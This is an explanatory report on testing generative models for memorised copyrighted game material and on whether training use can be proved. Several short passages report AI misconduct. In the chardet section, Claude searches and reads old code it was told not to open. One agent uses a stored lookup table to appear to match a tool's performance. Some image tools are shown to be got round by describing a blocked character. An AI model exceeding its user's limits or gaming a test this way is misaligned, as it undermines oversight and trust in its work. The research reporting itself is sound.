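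The choice of functions is another reason for caution. The judge was meant to keep confidential business logic and was told to reject programming exercises, but some got through. The Rust function solves a puzzle from the 2016 edition of Advent of Code, an annual programming contest. Another published example, which decides on a speeding ticket and allows five extra miles an hour on the driver's birthday, is an exercise from the teaching site CodingBat. Many people have posted their own solutions to both. This fits the researchers' finding that Python functions the larger model reproduced only in behaviour had an average of 83 near-duplicates in the training data, with similar meaning but different wording, compared with 14 for functions it didn't reproduce.

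The study is therefore good evidence that models learn logic which many people have written in different ways, but weaker evidence that a model would reproduce a private algorithm it had encountered once. Dozens of fan-made calculators may implement a popular role-playing game's damage formula, while the code that synchronises players' machines exists only at the studio. Meeus and colleagues say that a leak of any of their functions would violate intellectual property rights. That claim is too broad for copyright, which does not protect methods, though a leaked method could matter as a trade secret.

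Execution took two to five minutes per function, so the researchers looked for a faster substitute. The best was another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which rated how similarly two functions behaved. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the functions that behaved differently, it identified 68% of those that behaved the same, compared with 26% to 29% for text comparison. About 2% of the functions in this test behaved the same, so in a set of 10,000 the model would correctly flag about 134, miss 63 and wrongly flag 98. That is too many errors to rely on the ratings alone, but they work well as a first pass. Running the 232 flagged functions at two minutes each would take about eight hours, compared with two weeks for the whole set.

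### Commercial coding agents

The developers of OLMo-3, StarCoder and CrystalCoder publish their training data and earlier versions of their models, which makes the counterfactual test possible. Commercial developers seldom publish either, but there is some evidence that their models memorise code much less famous than the *Quake* routine. Meeus and colleagues note that OpenAI withdrew SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real bugs in open-source projects, after finding that leading models could reproduce the official fixes word for word or nearly so. The projects are popular, but few people write tutorials about their bug fixes.

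A more recent study, *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026), looked for memorised code in agents' ordinary work. It had four coding agents rebuild three published research tools that design proteins or drug-like molecules, without asking them to recite the original code. The agents had up to 12 hours, no web access, and either the abstract or the full text of the tool's paper. The same approach would suit a game whose source is public, because it shows whether an agent uses memorised code when it has a description to work from.

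The researchers then measured what share of each agent's code matched the original exactly in runs of at least 25 tokens. Here a token is a name, number or symbol in Python, so 25 tokens come to two or three lines. The table gives the average of up to three attempts for the two tools with public code. ProteinMPNN came out in 2022 and has many copies and adaptations online, while RFdiffusion3 dates from September 2025.

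| Agent | ProteinMPNN, abstract | ProteinMPNN, full paper | RFdiffusion3, abstract | RFdiffusion3, full paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 6.3% | 1.6% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

The study had no control for chance matches. Two programmers who implement the same paper and load the same data files will write a few identical lines, and the agents received ProteinMPNN's training data in its original format. The RFdiffusion3 figures suggest that such coincidences are rare, so 6.3% is hard to explain without some recall, but almost 94% of Claude Opus 5's code in those attempts had no such match.

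In a second check, a language model acting as a judge read the records of all 72 attempts and looked for details that the agent hadn't been given. It flagged 17 of the 24 attempts at ProteinMPNN, 4 of 24 at RFdiffusion3, and 3 of 24 at the third tool, whose code has never been public. In those last three the agent had the full paper, so the judge may have mistaken details from the paper for recall. The two checks also disagreed about Qwen's attempts at ProteinMPNN. The judge flagged five of the six, but Qwen's code hardly overlapped with the original. Muthupandiyan and colleagues call the overall evidence of memorisation moderate for ProteinMPNN and slight for the other two.

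Tests of behaviour alone can miss copying. GPT-5.6 Sol built a table of known protein structures and looked them up, which made it appear to match RFdiffusion3's performance at generating structures. Between 86% and 98% of its outputs were nearly identical to entries in a public database. An agent asked to rebuild a game's level generator could similarly store the original levels and output near-copies, which would all pass a playability test.

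### Clean-room rewrites

Software companies have long used clean-room rewrites to copy what a program does without copying its code. One team studies the original and writes a specification, and a second team that has never seen the original writes a new program from that specification. Hanmongkolchai gives the example of Phoenix Technologies, which cloned the basic start-up software of the IBM PC in this way. The separation helps show that the new code wasn't copied, because people who never saw the original code can't have copied it. A model trained on the original therefore can't serve as the second team.

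Hanmongkolchai tried to restore the separation by dividing the work between two models. A strong commercial model wrote instructions as comments, and a weaker model, trained on data chosen with more attention to licences, wrote the code. On a set of 105 Python editing problems, instructions from Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the success rate of one such weaker model, Comma, from 9% to 21%, compared with 58% for Gemini alone.

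A trial with the *Quake* routine showed how the separation can fail. The instructions, this time from GPT-4o mini, mentioned "a magic number" but didn't give it. StarCoder2, the second model, supplied the number, 0x5F3759DF. It had been given the function's name, but the number must have come from its own training. Comma, whose developers trained it only on openly licensed material, produced nonsense with or without the instructions. That may mean the routine wasn't in its training data, or that it writes code poorly. Choosing data by licence isn't a complete safeguard either, since people often repost code under a licence that its owner never granted.

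A dispute over chardet, a widely used Python library that detects a text's character encoding, tested the idea. Mark Pilgrim released chardet in 2006 under the LGPL, which requires modified versions to keep the same licence. Its maintainer, Dan Blanchard, rewrote it with Claude in five days and published the result in March 2026 as version 7.0.0, under the much more permissive MIT licence. According to Corbet's *The relicensing of chardet* (2026), Pilgrim objected that this was not a clean-room rewrite, because the people responsible had "ample exposure" to the old code. Blanchard replied that a clean room was only a means to an end, and that the new code was independent.

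In *chardet rewrite controversy*, Blanchard confirms much of the objection, calling the process an approximation of a clean room and accepting that Claude had trained on chardet. Without looking anything up, Claude could describe the old design in detail, including how it ruled out impossible encodings byte by byte. But it left out several components, got a formula wrong, and invented names such as ME_ONE for states that have only numbers in the real code. The description shows that Claude had learned the design, but the invented names suggest it wasn't reciting the source. Nobody asked Claude to continue the original files, which would have been the proper test of whether it could recite them.

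The strongest evidence for independence is in the finished code. Blanchard compared versions with JPlag, a plagiarism detector that ignores formatting and variable names, and found an average similarity of 0.04% between versions 6.0.0 and 7.0.0. This average can be misleadingly low, however. It was only 3.3% between 5.2.0 and 6.0.0, which shared the same basic design, because 6.0.0 had added about 250,000 lines of generated data. JPlag's other score, which divides the matching code by the length of the shorter program, was still 80% for that pair. It was 1.3% for 6.0.0 and 7.0.0, so the added data doesn't explain the rewrite's low similarity.

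Corbet points out that a translation of chardet into another language, such as Lisp, would also score very low, yet most people would agree that it derived from the original. Token matching therefore can't exclude a Type IV copy. But a faithful translation would keep the old design and mistakes, and version 7.0.0 has neither. It replaces a collection of competing detectors with a sequence of twelve stages, runs 41 times as fast, and identifies more of the test files correctly. Willison (2026) quotes Richard Fontana, who co-wrote the LGPL's third version and saw no basis for requiring the new release to use the LGPL. Fontana wrote that nobody had identified any copyrightable expression that survived from the earlier versions.

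A model that has trained on a program can't do a clean-room rewrite in the strict sense, but it can apparently still write an independent replacement. Showing that the replacement is independent requires comparing the finished code with the original, since the process is no longer sufficient proof. For most commercial games, whose source was never public, the risk of copying comes mainly from what the model can read while it works, including any decompiled version of the game.

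Blanchard told Claude not to look at the old code, but on the first day it tried to search his local copy, and he had to refuse permission. Two days later, after the core of the program was finished, it fetched and read a 567-line file from the old version to check how some settings behaved. He could show when this happened, and which files Claude had never opened, because he had kept the complete transcripts.

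## Tests on images, characters and other game assets

A copied picture is harder to detect automatically than a copied sentence, because resizing or recompressing it can change every pixel. In a full test on images, the tester therefore prompts the model, searches a collection of originals for the one nearest to the output, and scores how close the two are. Most published tests on game material skip the search and only check whether a character is recognisable.

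That is a much looser standard than memorisation. A model can draw Mario without reproducing any image, mesh or texture from a Nintendo game, as with the picture of Darth Vader on a bicycle. (A mesh is the net of small flat faces that forms a 3D object's surface, and a texture is the picture wrapped around it.) To show that a model has memorised one of the game's files, a tester must match the output to that file.

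### What each prompt can show

| Prompt | Example | What a close match shows |
|---|---|---|
| The character's name | "Mario" | The model has learned what the name refers to |
| A description without the name | "videogame, plumber" | The model adds details that the user didn't ask for |
| A caption from the training data | The exact text attached to one screenshot | The model may have memorised that screenshot |

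If a prompt names a character and the model fails to draw it, the provider may only be blocking the name. Describing the character instead avoids this problem, but the description can reveal too much of the design. A request for a moustached plumber in a red cap and blue overalls already contains most of Mario's design, so a model that had never seen him might draw something similar. The prompt "videogame, plumber" includes neither the cap nor the moustache, so if the model draws them, they must come from what it learned.

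Training captions are the closest equivalent to the prefixes in text tests, because image generators learn each picture together with its caption. *Ghost in the Encoder* (2026), summarising earlier work, reports that highly specific training captions can make image models produce near-perfect replicas of training pictures. Few commercial developers publish their captions, so an outsider usually has to guess them from the web pages where a picture appears.

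### Scoring the nearest original

A copy detector such as SSCD converts each picture into a list of numbers so that edited versions of the same picture get similar lists. More general measures compare subject and style, so they can give a high similarity score to two pictures of Mario that were drawn independently. With either method, the tester needs to know what score two independent works normally get.

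*PhraseVAE and PhraseLDM* (2025), a study of computer-generated music, compares each new melody with the two nearest melodies in the training data. If the new melody is very close to the nearest one and clearly different from the second, the model has probably copied the nearest. This method would fail on a famous game theme, because the training data may contain dozens of uploads and cover versions, and the second-nearest melody would be just as close. The tester would have to group the duplicates first.

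Pu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in 3D Shape Generation*, used real items that the model hadn't trained on as a control. For any item x and training set T, they calculated the distance to the nearest training item:

d(x) = the smallest value of distance(x, t) for any t in T

They measured how far generated shapes and held-out real shapes were from the training data, then compared the two sets of distances with a rank test. A negative score means that the generated shapes tend to be closer to the training data than the held-out shapes are, which is evidence of copying. The score describes the model as a whole, so someone testing for a particular game would still have to inspect the closest pairs of generated and training shapes.

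An open-weight model can also be tested without finding the right prompt. In *Copyright Infringement Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Differential Privacy*, Man, Wei and Chen (2025) fine-tune the model in two directions, to learn an item and to unlearn it, which simulates training with and without that item. This can indicate whether the model learned the item, but not how often a user would see it.

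### Early tests on game characters

In January 2024, Marcus and Southen's *Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem* showed recognisable film and game characters generated with Midjourney v6 and OpenAI's DALL-E 3. Some prompts named a film, while others described a character without naming the character or the work. On DALL-E 3, the prompt "animated toys" alone produced a range of trademarked characters. Marcus and Southen found hundreds of examples in two weeks.

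Some of the Midjourney images closely resembled specific film frames, and the single word "screencap" produced several of these. Such images are better evidence of memorisation than images that only resemble a character, because a frame has its own pose, lighting and camera angle, which a model wouldn't learn from pictures of the character in general. One image matched a toy company's publicity photograph instead of the film, so a search for the nearest original has to cover more than the studio's own files. Marcus and Southen compared the pictures by eye and didn't report how many prompts failed. They describe such outputs as existence proofs, which show that reproduction can happen but not how often.

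*Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2024) measured how often models generate copyrighted characters, using a list of 50 from 18 studios and subsidiaries. Ten of the characters come from games: Mario, Link, Kirby, Pikachu, Bulbasaur, Squirtle, Sonic, Pac-Man, Chun-Li and Cuphead. The rest are mostly from animation and superhero films. The main tests used Playground v2.5, an open-weight image model.

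To find indirect prompts, the researchers had GPT-4 write 60-word descriptions of each character and list 50 related keywords. They then ranked the keywords by how often each appeared alongside the character's name in the captions of LAION-2B, a large scraped collection of images. Playground produced about 60% of the characters from their names and about 48% from the descriptions. It did almost as well with the top five keywords as with the descriptions, and better with the top twenty. The four open-weight image models in the study each produced between 25 and 34 of the 50 characters from their names.

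In one run, Playground produced 33 characters from their exact names, but only one after the researchers randomly replaced three letters in each name. DALL-E 3 blocked the names but accepted some descriptions of the characters.

The 48% is harder to interpret than the 60%, because a 60-word description can list most of a character's costume, and some of those images may show only that the model followed instructions. Testing the model with equally long descriptions of newly designed characters would show how often that happens. The automatic judge, GPT-4V, also made mistakes. It agreed with the majority of the human annotators on 82.5% of 200 images, but on only 69% when it was told which character to look for. A judge that isn't told the expected answer is therefore the better choice.

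### Newer image and video models

Newer image models still produce recognisable characters. *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* (Hoag, Modas and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 of them in March 2026, eleven commercial and three open-weight. The Sony AI researchers used 201 subjects, including celebrities, company logos and 35 game characters, such as Donkey Kong and Aloy from *Horizon Zero Dawn*. On average, about half of the prompts that named the subject produced something recognisable, compared with 27–28% of those that didn't.

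These averages depend on both what the models can draw and what their providers allow. Amazon's Titan Image G2 refused about half of all prompts, Stability AI's commercial models refused about 1%, and the open-weight models refused none. Hoag and colleagues counted a refusal as a prompt that produced nothing recognisable, so a low rate may reflect a strict filter rather than an inability to draw the characters. Even so, every model produced recognisable material for more than 10% of prompts, and six did so for more than 40%.

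The rates are only approximate, because the detector was another AI model with limited accuracy. Its F1 score, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of real cases found, was 0.71 out of a possible 1. About 46% of the images used to check it contained the subject, so answering "yes" every time would have scored 0.63. The more popular subjects appeared 1.7 times as often as the less popular ones, but Hoag and colleagues acknowledge that this may be because the detector is better at recognising famous characters. The indirect prompts could also include many identifying details, such as the golden lasso, tiara, star emblem and red and blue bodysuit listed in the one for Wonder Woman.

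Video models have had less systematic testing. VideoFusion, the one video model in the 2024 study, produced about 28 of the 50 characters from their names. *Copyright Leakage Detection in AI Generated Videos* (2026) describes 500 clips for testing detectors. Half of them were generated from a copyrighted picture, so a match in those clips is evidence of copying from the input, not of recall. The other 250 were generated from text alone, and the benchmark treats them all as free of copyrighted material. That assumption is risky because VideoFusion produced copyrighted characters from text prompts.

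### Zelda material in a test video

In June 2026, Sebastian Aaltonen, a former principal engineer at Unity and Ubisoft, posted footage of a character moving through a fantasy landscape. He said one senior developer had made it in five days with his team's new tools and engine, and that the team's pipeline had generated all the assets with AI. Reid Southen, who had run the Midjourney tests, noticed the Triforce, the three-triangle emblem from *The Legend of Zelda*, in the footage. Time Extension's *This Is from Zelda, If You Didn't Know* adds that music from the series is clearly audible and that the character's grunts are almost identical to those of Link, the series' hero. Aaltonen replied that the developer would regenerate the emblem and that the team had started discussing automated checks for copyright problems.

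Nobody can calculate a rate from this footage without knowing how many assets the pipeline generated. Three recognisable items would be alarming out of thirty, but much less so out of thirty thousand. The public account also doesn't identify the underlying models or give the prompts, so the developer may have asked for something like *Zelda* or supplied a reference file. The music is better evidence than the emblem, because a model could produce three stacked triangles by chance. But the report relies on listening, and someone would have to compare the music with Nintendo's recordings to tell copied audio from a new performance of a memorised tune. Time Extension's conclusion that AI regurgitates popular works "almost 1:1" goes further than this evidence supports.

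### 3D models and textures

Pu and colleagues checked seven distance measures against human judgments on 133 generated chairs, cars, aeroplanes and tables. Light Field Distance, which compares the outlines of two objects from ten viewpoints, was the most accurate. Copy detectors designed for photographs did poorly on rendered views of the shapes.

Older generators trained on small collections produced near-exact replicas. On chairs, one version of LAS-Diffusion scored −7.02, while Michelangelo, a newer model, scored 9.25, with no sign of copying. Trellis, which trained on about 500,000 shapes, scored from −0.67 for its smallest version to −2.19 for its largest. That may mean larger versions copy more, but Pu and colleagues prompted Trellis with training captions, which they caution can lower the score even for a model that doesn't copy.

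The researchers also trained an image model and a 3D model on the same 50,000 objects with the same captions. On the best measure for each, the image model scored −8.71 and the 3D model −5.60, where a lower score is a stronger sign of memorisation. Their explanation is that a plain picture of an object contains less information than its full shape, and models tend to memorise simpler data. A busy game screenshot is more complex than those pictures, so the result may not apply to screenshots. More detailed captions also increased copying, which suggests that a prompt describing one particular sword is a better test than "fantasy sword".

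A generated object can match the outline of a game's asset without reproducing its mesh. Many recent generators, including the one in these experiments, learn from points sampled on an object's surface and build a new surface. Even a perfectly memorised shape would normally have a different arrangement of faces from the original, so a tester who compared the files directly would miss the match.

No comparable study of texture generators appears to exist. Because a texture is a flat image, an ordinary copy detector should work if the tester compares the output with the texture file rather than with a screenshot, where lighting and perspective have altered the texture.

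### Music and sound

A model can copy a game's theme as a recording, with the same notes and sound, or as a composition, with the same tune on different instruments. No single measure is best for both. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026) reports that few developers measure memorisation. For recordings, it cites a finding that comparing spectrograms, which chart the strength of each pitch over time, works better than searching with general-purpose numerical summaries of the sound. It also reports that memorisation increases as training sets shrink, which is relevant to anyone who fine-tunes a model on a single soundtrack.

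*YuE* (2025) tested whether an open model that generates songs copies its training data. It gave the model 30-second clips and the original lyrics from 1,200 training examples, then compared the results with the training songs using a program designed to recognise cover versions. Even the highest 1% of scores were well below those for real covers, and the paper concluded that the model recombines what it has learned. But it reported the overall distribution of scores, which could hide a few copied songs.

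Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs*, instead listened to every suspicious match. They generated 994 instrumental parts with their own model, MixAudio, which takes audio as its prompt, and used four programs to search its training data for matches. The programs flagged 171 parts, and listeners confirmed that 32 matched a training recording. In 31 of those cases, the prompt came from a recording that the developers had registered twice, so the model may have matched the second copy just by following the prompt. The remaining case was a clear reproduction. The model produced it again in all eight repeat attempts with the original inputs, but in none of eight without the backing track, so a tester without that track would probably have missed it.

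Kim and colleagues' own program, musicDNA, which compares compositions, found 29 of the 32 matches, while CLAP, a general-purpose audio measure, found one. About half of the parts that musicDNA flagged were false alarms, so a person still has to listen to them. None of the confirmed cases had the same tune in a different sound, so the study doesn't show how well any of these programs would detect a game theme played on new instruments. The researchers did the listening themselves and didn't check vocals, bass or drums.

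*Bob's Confetti* (2025) cites earlier work in which MusicGen, another music model, reproduced near-exact fragments when prompted with training samples. It also cites an experiment in which inaudible watermarks in the training audio reappeared in the output. A watermark is useful evidence because a model would not otherwise produce it. If many tracks carry the same watermark, its presence in the output shows that the model trained on that audio, but not that it memorised any particular track. There seems to have been little separate testing of short sound effects, such as a jump or a grunt.

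### Playable worlds

Some models generate video that responds to a player's controls. They predict each new frame from the previous frames and the latest input, without running the game's code. *From Pixels to States* (2026) distinguishes systems trained on a single game, such as GameNGen and Oasis, from more general ones, such as Google's Genie 3.

GameNGen was trained on recorded play of *Doom*, so its output is supposed to look like *Doom*. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) calls its frames indistinguishable from the original engine's, while *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) says only that the visual quality is comparable. Neither description establishes whether the model reproduces particular recorded frames. A tester could check by comparing its output with the nearest frames in the training footage, then doing the same with new recordings of the same rooms as a control. Without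 that control, almost any frame would look copied, since two players in the same corridor see nearly the same thing.

A model may also produce a convincing frame without having stored the level. Microsoft's Muse produced a playable imitation of *Quake II* in 2025, and UBC Video Game Law's *AI and Gaming* relays a player's complaint that the scene changed every time they looked at the floor. Muse had evidently learned what the level looks like, but the changing scene suggests that it had no fixed map to extract.

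General models can imitate games too. In *Project Genie*, Rivas, Breece and Chambers (2026) announced on 29 January that some US subscribers could use Google's technology to create their own worlds. According to Kotaku, Jay Peters of The Verge used it to make playable imitations of *Super Mario 64* and *The Legend of Zelda: Breath of the Wild*, each limited to a minute. The tool had some specific safeguards for copyrighted material, although ScreenHub's *Google’s Project Genie AI game creation tool is already sparking copyright takedowns* suggests otherwise. Nintendo Wire reports that the tool rejected character names from *Kingdom Hearts*, then produced a close look-alike when Peters described the game in plainer terms.

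To Peters's surprise, Link opened a paraglider after jumping in the *Zelda* world, as players often make him do in *Breath of the Wild*. Nintendo Life's *Google's 'Project Genie' Is Basically A Massive Plagiarism Tool* (2026) quotes his explanation that the model probably learned this from videos of people playing the game. This behavior is good evidence that such videos were in the training data, but it is too common to identify any one of them. Shortly before Peters published his article, Project Genie stopped generating worlds based on *Super Mario 64*, so later testers couldn't repeat that part of his test.

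## Error rates, and whether training use can be proved

Suppose a copy detector gives a generated picture and a game screenshot a similarity score of 0.4. If screenshots the model never saw often score as high, the match is little evidence of copying. The null distribution is the distribution of scores that arise without copying. A score's p-value is the probability of getting a score at least that high from it.

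Majhi and Bagchi (2026), in *The Null Is the Hard Part*, argue that most auditors of image generators pick a cut-off, count the outputs above it, and report a memorisation rate without knowing how many of the matches are false alarms. They propose one test for a whole model and another for single images.

### Testing a whole model

The whole-model test needs samples from the model, some of its training images, and an equal number of held-out images, meaning comparable ones that it didn't train on. It works as follows:

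1. Choose a measure of how much more the samples resemble the training images than the held-out ones, and calculate it.
2. Pool the real images, give half of them the label "training" and half the label "held-out" at random, and calculate the measure again. Do this 199 times.
3. Count the shuffles that score at least as high as the real labels. If there are c of them, p = (1 + c) / 200.

If a model hasn't memorised anything, it should treat its training images no differently from others in the same pool, so the real labels should give a result similar to a random shuffle of them. If the real labels give a stronger result than all 199 shuffles, p is 0.005. This p-value is exact only if the training images were chosen at random from the pool. A released game's images weren't chosen that way, and a studio's unpublished art may differ from its published art in finish or subject.

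An older data-copying test, from 2020, checks whether a model's samples lie closer to the training images than held-out images do. It can wrongly flag a model that makes only typical pictures, because those lie close to everything. Majhi and Bagchi show this using random points instead of pictures. Their artificial model never saw the training points and stayed near the centre of the data. By the older test, the evidence of copying was overwhelming, while the shuffling test gave a p-value of 0.91. Similarly, if a model always draws a generic pixel-art knight, its drawings will be close to many real ones even if it copied none of them.

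The researchers then tried several measures on 29 small image generators. They counted a sample as a copy if its distance from a training image was within a quarter of the typical distance between a real image and its nearest neighbour. Four generators copied heavily, 24 copied almost nothing, and they set aside one borderline case.

| Test | Heavy copiers detected (of 4) | Others flagged (of 24) |
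|---|---|---|
| Older data-copying test | 4 | 10 |
| Share of samples nearest to a training image, with shuffling | 4 | 7 |
| Count of near-duplicates, with shuffling | 4 | 0 |

The seven in the middle row are cases where the shuffling test correctly detected a slight lean towards the training images, which a model can have without copying any of them. Counting only near-duplicates makes the test specific to copying. It also makes the test more sensitive. When the researchers planted ten copies among 500 samples from a model that copied nothing, the near-duplicate count detected them in every trial, while the nearest-image measure needed about fifty copies.

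Some of these generators differed only in how many images they trained on, which had a dramatic effect:

| Training images | Copies among 500 samples |
|---|---|
| 100 | 483 |
| 200 | 401 |
| 500 | 103 |
| 1,000 | 2 |
| 5,000 | 0 |
| 50,000 | 0 |

Every model in the table trained for the same number of steps, so the 200-image model processed each picture about 64,000 times and the 50,000-image model about 256 times. Repetition therefore explains at least part of the difference. Training the 1,000-image model for three times as long raised its number of copies from 2 to 24. This suggests that training at length on a few hundred sprites from one game risks copying them, although the models tested were tiny and trained on 32-by-32-pixel photographs.

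The zero in the last row doesn't rule out copying, because the researchers compared the samples with only 2,000 of the 50,000 training images. If copies were spread evenly over the training set, a model that copied in 70 of its 500 samples would still have a 6% chance of showing none in this comparison. That much copying is unlikely, though, because the researchers also found no copies with 5,000 training images, where they checked 40% of the set.

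### Testing a single image

A studio usually wants to know about particular pictures, and one picture leaves nothing to shuffle. Majhi and Bagchi instead compare it with control images, which are similar pictures that the model isn't known to have memorised. They prompt the model with each picture's own caption and score the outputs against that picture. With N controls:

p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high) / (N + 1)

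Testing many pictures also produces false positives. Among 1,000 pictures that the model hasn't memorised, about 50 will have a p-value of 0.05 or less by chance. The false discovery rate is the average share of flagged pictures that the model hasn't memorised. To keep it at 5%, the standard Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the m p-values from lowest to highest, finds the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most 0.05 × k/m, and flags the first k pictures.

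The researchers applied this to Stable Diffusion v1.4, an open-weight image model, and 61 pictures that an existing benchmark lists as memorised. They used 300 controls and scored each picture by the median similarity of its outputs. The audit certified 36 of the 61. At k = 36 the limit is about 0.03, so a picture could pass only if no more than seven of the 300 controls scored as high. Using the highest similarity instead of the median, with equal numbers of outputs for pictures and controls, raised the count to about 46. The model reproduces most of the extra pictures only occasionally, but an owner may still care about them.

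Certification by the audit shows that the outputs are closer to a picture than its caption would explain, but they may not be near-exact copies. Only 39 of the 1,826 outputs were nearly identical to one of the pictures pixel by pixel, and most of the other matches reproduced the layout, so someone still has to look at the outputs.

Badly chosen controls can invalidate the result. When the researchers ranked each picture against random pictures, the test flagged 596 of 2,365 controls. A caption describes its picture, so the output will normally resemble that picture more than a random one. A tester who compares a generated Mario with a Mario screenshot and a thousand unrelated photographs will make the same mistake. The controls should be other Mario screenshots, each with outputs generated from its own caption.

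The tester also has to decide what counts as one item. On Stable Diffusion 2, the audit certified none of 164 pictures, although three quarters of the outputs closely matched some picture in the set. Many of the pictures were advertisements showing the same room with different floors, and the model had learned the room. Games also contain many families of near-identical assets, such as one enemy sprite in five colours, and comparing each output with only one member of a family would miss most of the copying.

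### Judging one work by the model's confidence

An owner may also want to know whether the developer trained on a work at all, even if the model can't reproduce it. Membership inference can be used to try to determine this from the model's behaviour. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) demonstrated the method on systems that sort data into categories. With language models, the usual clue is the probability the model gives a passage. Stock phrases get high probabilities whether or not the model was trained on the work, so the better tests also use a reference model, as the code tests did.

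In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence on how well this works. They repeated the last 50 billion tokens of main training for a small version of OLMo 2, using the developer's data in its original order. They paired 7,814 documents with others of similar source, length and difficulty, then randomly chose one from each pair to insert into the training data. The developer's own model, trained without the inserted documents, served as a nearly perfect reference.

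The main results cover 4,832 pairs of documents new to the model. One document from each pair was inserted once into the training data. Training on a document raised the probability of each of its tokens by about 2% on average, and the inserted document gained more than its partner in 85% of pairs. But the gains varied so much that a threshold with a 1% false-positive rate caught only 3.8% of the inserted documents. A refined score caught 8.8%. Tests without a reference model did little better than guessing.

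Even a 1% false-positive rate can be far too high. If one in 500 suspected documents had really been in the training data, more than 99 of every 100 accusations would be wrong. The test works better on repeated documents. It caught about 79% of scientific papers that the researchers had inserted eight times, although that figure is based on only about 100 pairs.

Much more computing power doesn't solve the problem. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained thousands of models so they could use 128 reference models in each test. Under normal training conditions, the chance that the test scored a random training item above a random unseen one never reached 70%. Guessing would give 50%.

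A developer could also weaken the tests by rewording the data before training. In *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on paraphrased text and found that nine membership inference tests got much worse at recognising the originals. They conclude that membership inference alone isn't sufficient evidence in a copyright case.

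### Judging a whole collection

Dataset inference adds up the weak signals from many items and compares the total with that for held-out material. In their experiment, Banaei and colleagues needed 13 matched pairs to detect training 80% of the time at a 5% false-positive rate. They needed 87 pairs when they used a weaker reference model, an earlier published version of OLMo 2. A role-playing game has far more than 87 item descriptions, so the method looks promising for games.

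Comparable material is hard to find. When the researchers compared posts from a question-and-answer site with 13 scientific papers they had never inserted into the training data, the test wrongly flagged the papers in more than 99.9% of trials. Training on other papers had made all papers more probable, and by more than including a particular paper would. Comparing a fantasy game's script with a racing game's could produce the same error if the model was trained on a lot of fantasy. Testing more lines wouldn't help, because the bias affects all of them.

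Results outside such controlled experiments are mixed. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tested three methods on 25 models, and they gave the right answer in 201 of 335 evaluations. When the suspect and held-out texts came from the same source, ordinary dataset inference was right in 28 of 32 cases, but it gave false positives when the texts differed in kind. Two methods that don't need held-out text were right in 12 and 16 of the same 32 cases. Half of those cases involved real training data, and random guessing would have been right in about 16.

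Good held-out text is hard to find even for a single writer. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) reports measurable differences between one author's blog posts in the training data and a random selection of the same author's posts that were left out. Dialogue cut from a game would probably be a worse match, since writers usually cut lines for a reason.

Most of these methods also need token probabilities, which rules out most commercial models. *Hey, That's My Data!* (2025) avoids this requirement by fine-tuning the model on part of the collection and measuring how much its outputs change. It reports that outputs shift more for material from the original training data. The method still needs held-out text that the model was not trained on, so it has the same weakness.

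### The case against proof after the fact

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that better methods won't fix this. An accuser has to show that a model not trained on the work would rarely give the same result. For a commercial model, that would mean retraining it without the work, which outsiders can't do. Comparing the model's results on the work with its results on newer works is a poor substitute, because newer works mention newer events and may differ in style.

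Comparing a published text with an unpublished draft can also mislead, because publication changes the rest of the training data. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling had chosen her hero's name at random and could as easily have written about Leo Osborne. A model trained on Wikipedia but never on the novels would still assign the published text a higher probability than the Osborne version, because the web is full of references to Harry Potter. Similarly, a model trained only on reviews and wikis of *The Legend of Zelda* would probably assign a higher probability to the real script than to a draft with a different hero.

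The argument against treating a membership score as proof is convincing. The scores still have some value, since the coin-flip experiment shows that they can detect a real effect of training. But that experiment had a known error rate because of the coin flip, and no studio's back catalogue has been randomized in this way. Courts can also use other evidence. Ertan and colleagues note that the 2025 ruling on training in *Bartz v. Anthropic* relied on documents and the company's admissions, without any technical analysis of the model.

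### Planting markers before publication

An owner can create the missing randomness before releasing a work. In the simplest version, the owner generates 1,000 random strings, picks one by chance, hides it in the work and keeps the others secret. Later, a tester ranks all 1,000 by the probability the model gives them. If the model never trained on the hidden string, every rank is equally likely, so:

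false-positive rate ≤ k / (number of possible strings)

when the tester makes an accusation only if the hidden string is in the top k. A place in the top ten of 1,000 gives a rate of at most 1%, and nobody has to retrain the model or find matching texts. The string must carry no meaning, so that it doesn't influence what other people write. If another site copies the page with the string included, the test will show that the model trained on the marked text, but not where the developer got it.

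Getting a model to remember the marker is difficult. A random string that appears once will have little effect on the model, and one that appears thousands of times is easy to filter out. *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge* (Cui, Wei and colleagues, 2025) instead describes markers made of plausible passages about something that doesn't exist. These markers survived further training, and a tester can check for them by asking the model questions, even on a commercial service. A studio could invent a minor kingdom in a game's lore as a marker, but if players added it to a wiki, the model could learn about it without training on the studio's text.

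*Perturb Your Data* (2025) proposes publishing one rewording of a text, keeping others private, and comparing the model's scores for the published and private versions. Watermarking instead uses a secret key to favour certain words throughout the text. Zhang and colleagues cite work that detected a watermark when it was in as little as 5% of the training text. One game's script would not make up 5% of a commercial model's data, but it could easily make up that much of a hobbyist's fine-tuning set.

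Adding markers doesn't help with text that is already public, but a studio can still mark its next patch. Some older games may contain accidental markers, because certain engines give each asset file a long random identifier. If a project leaked, a tester could rank its real identifiers against freshly generated ones. This would work only if the model had retained strings that may appear very few times in its training data.

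### Training without reproduction, and reproduction without training

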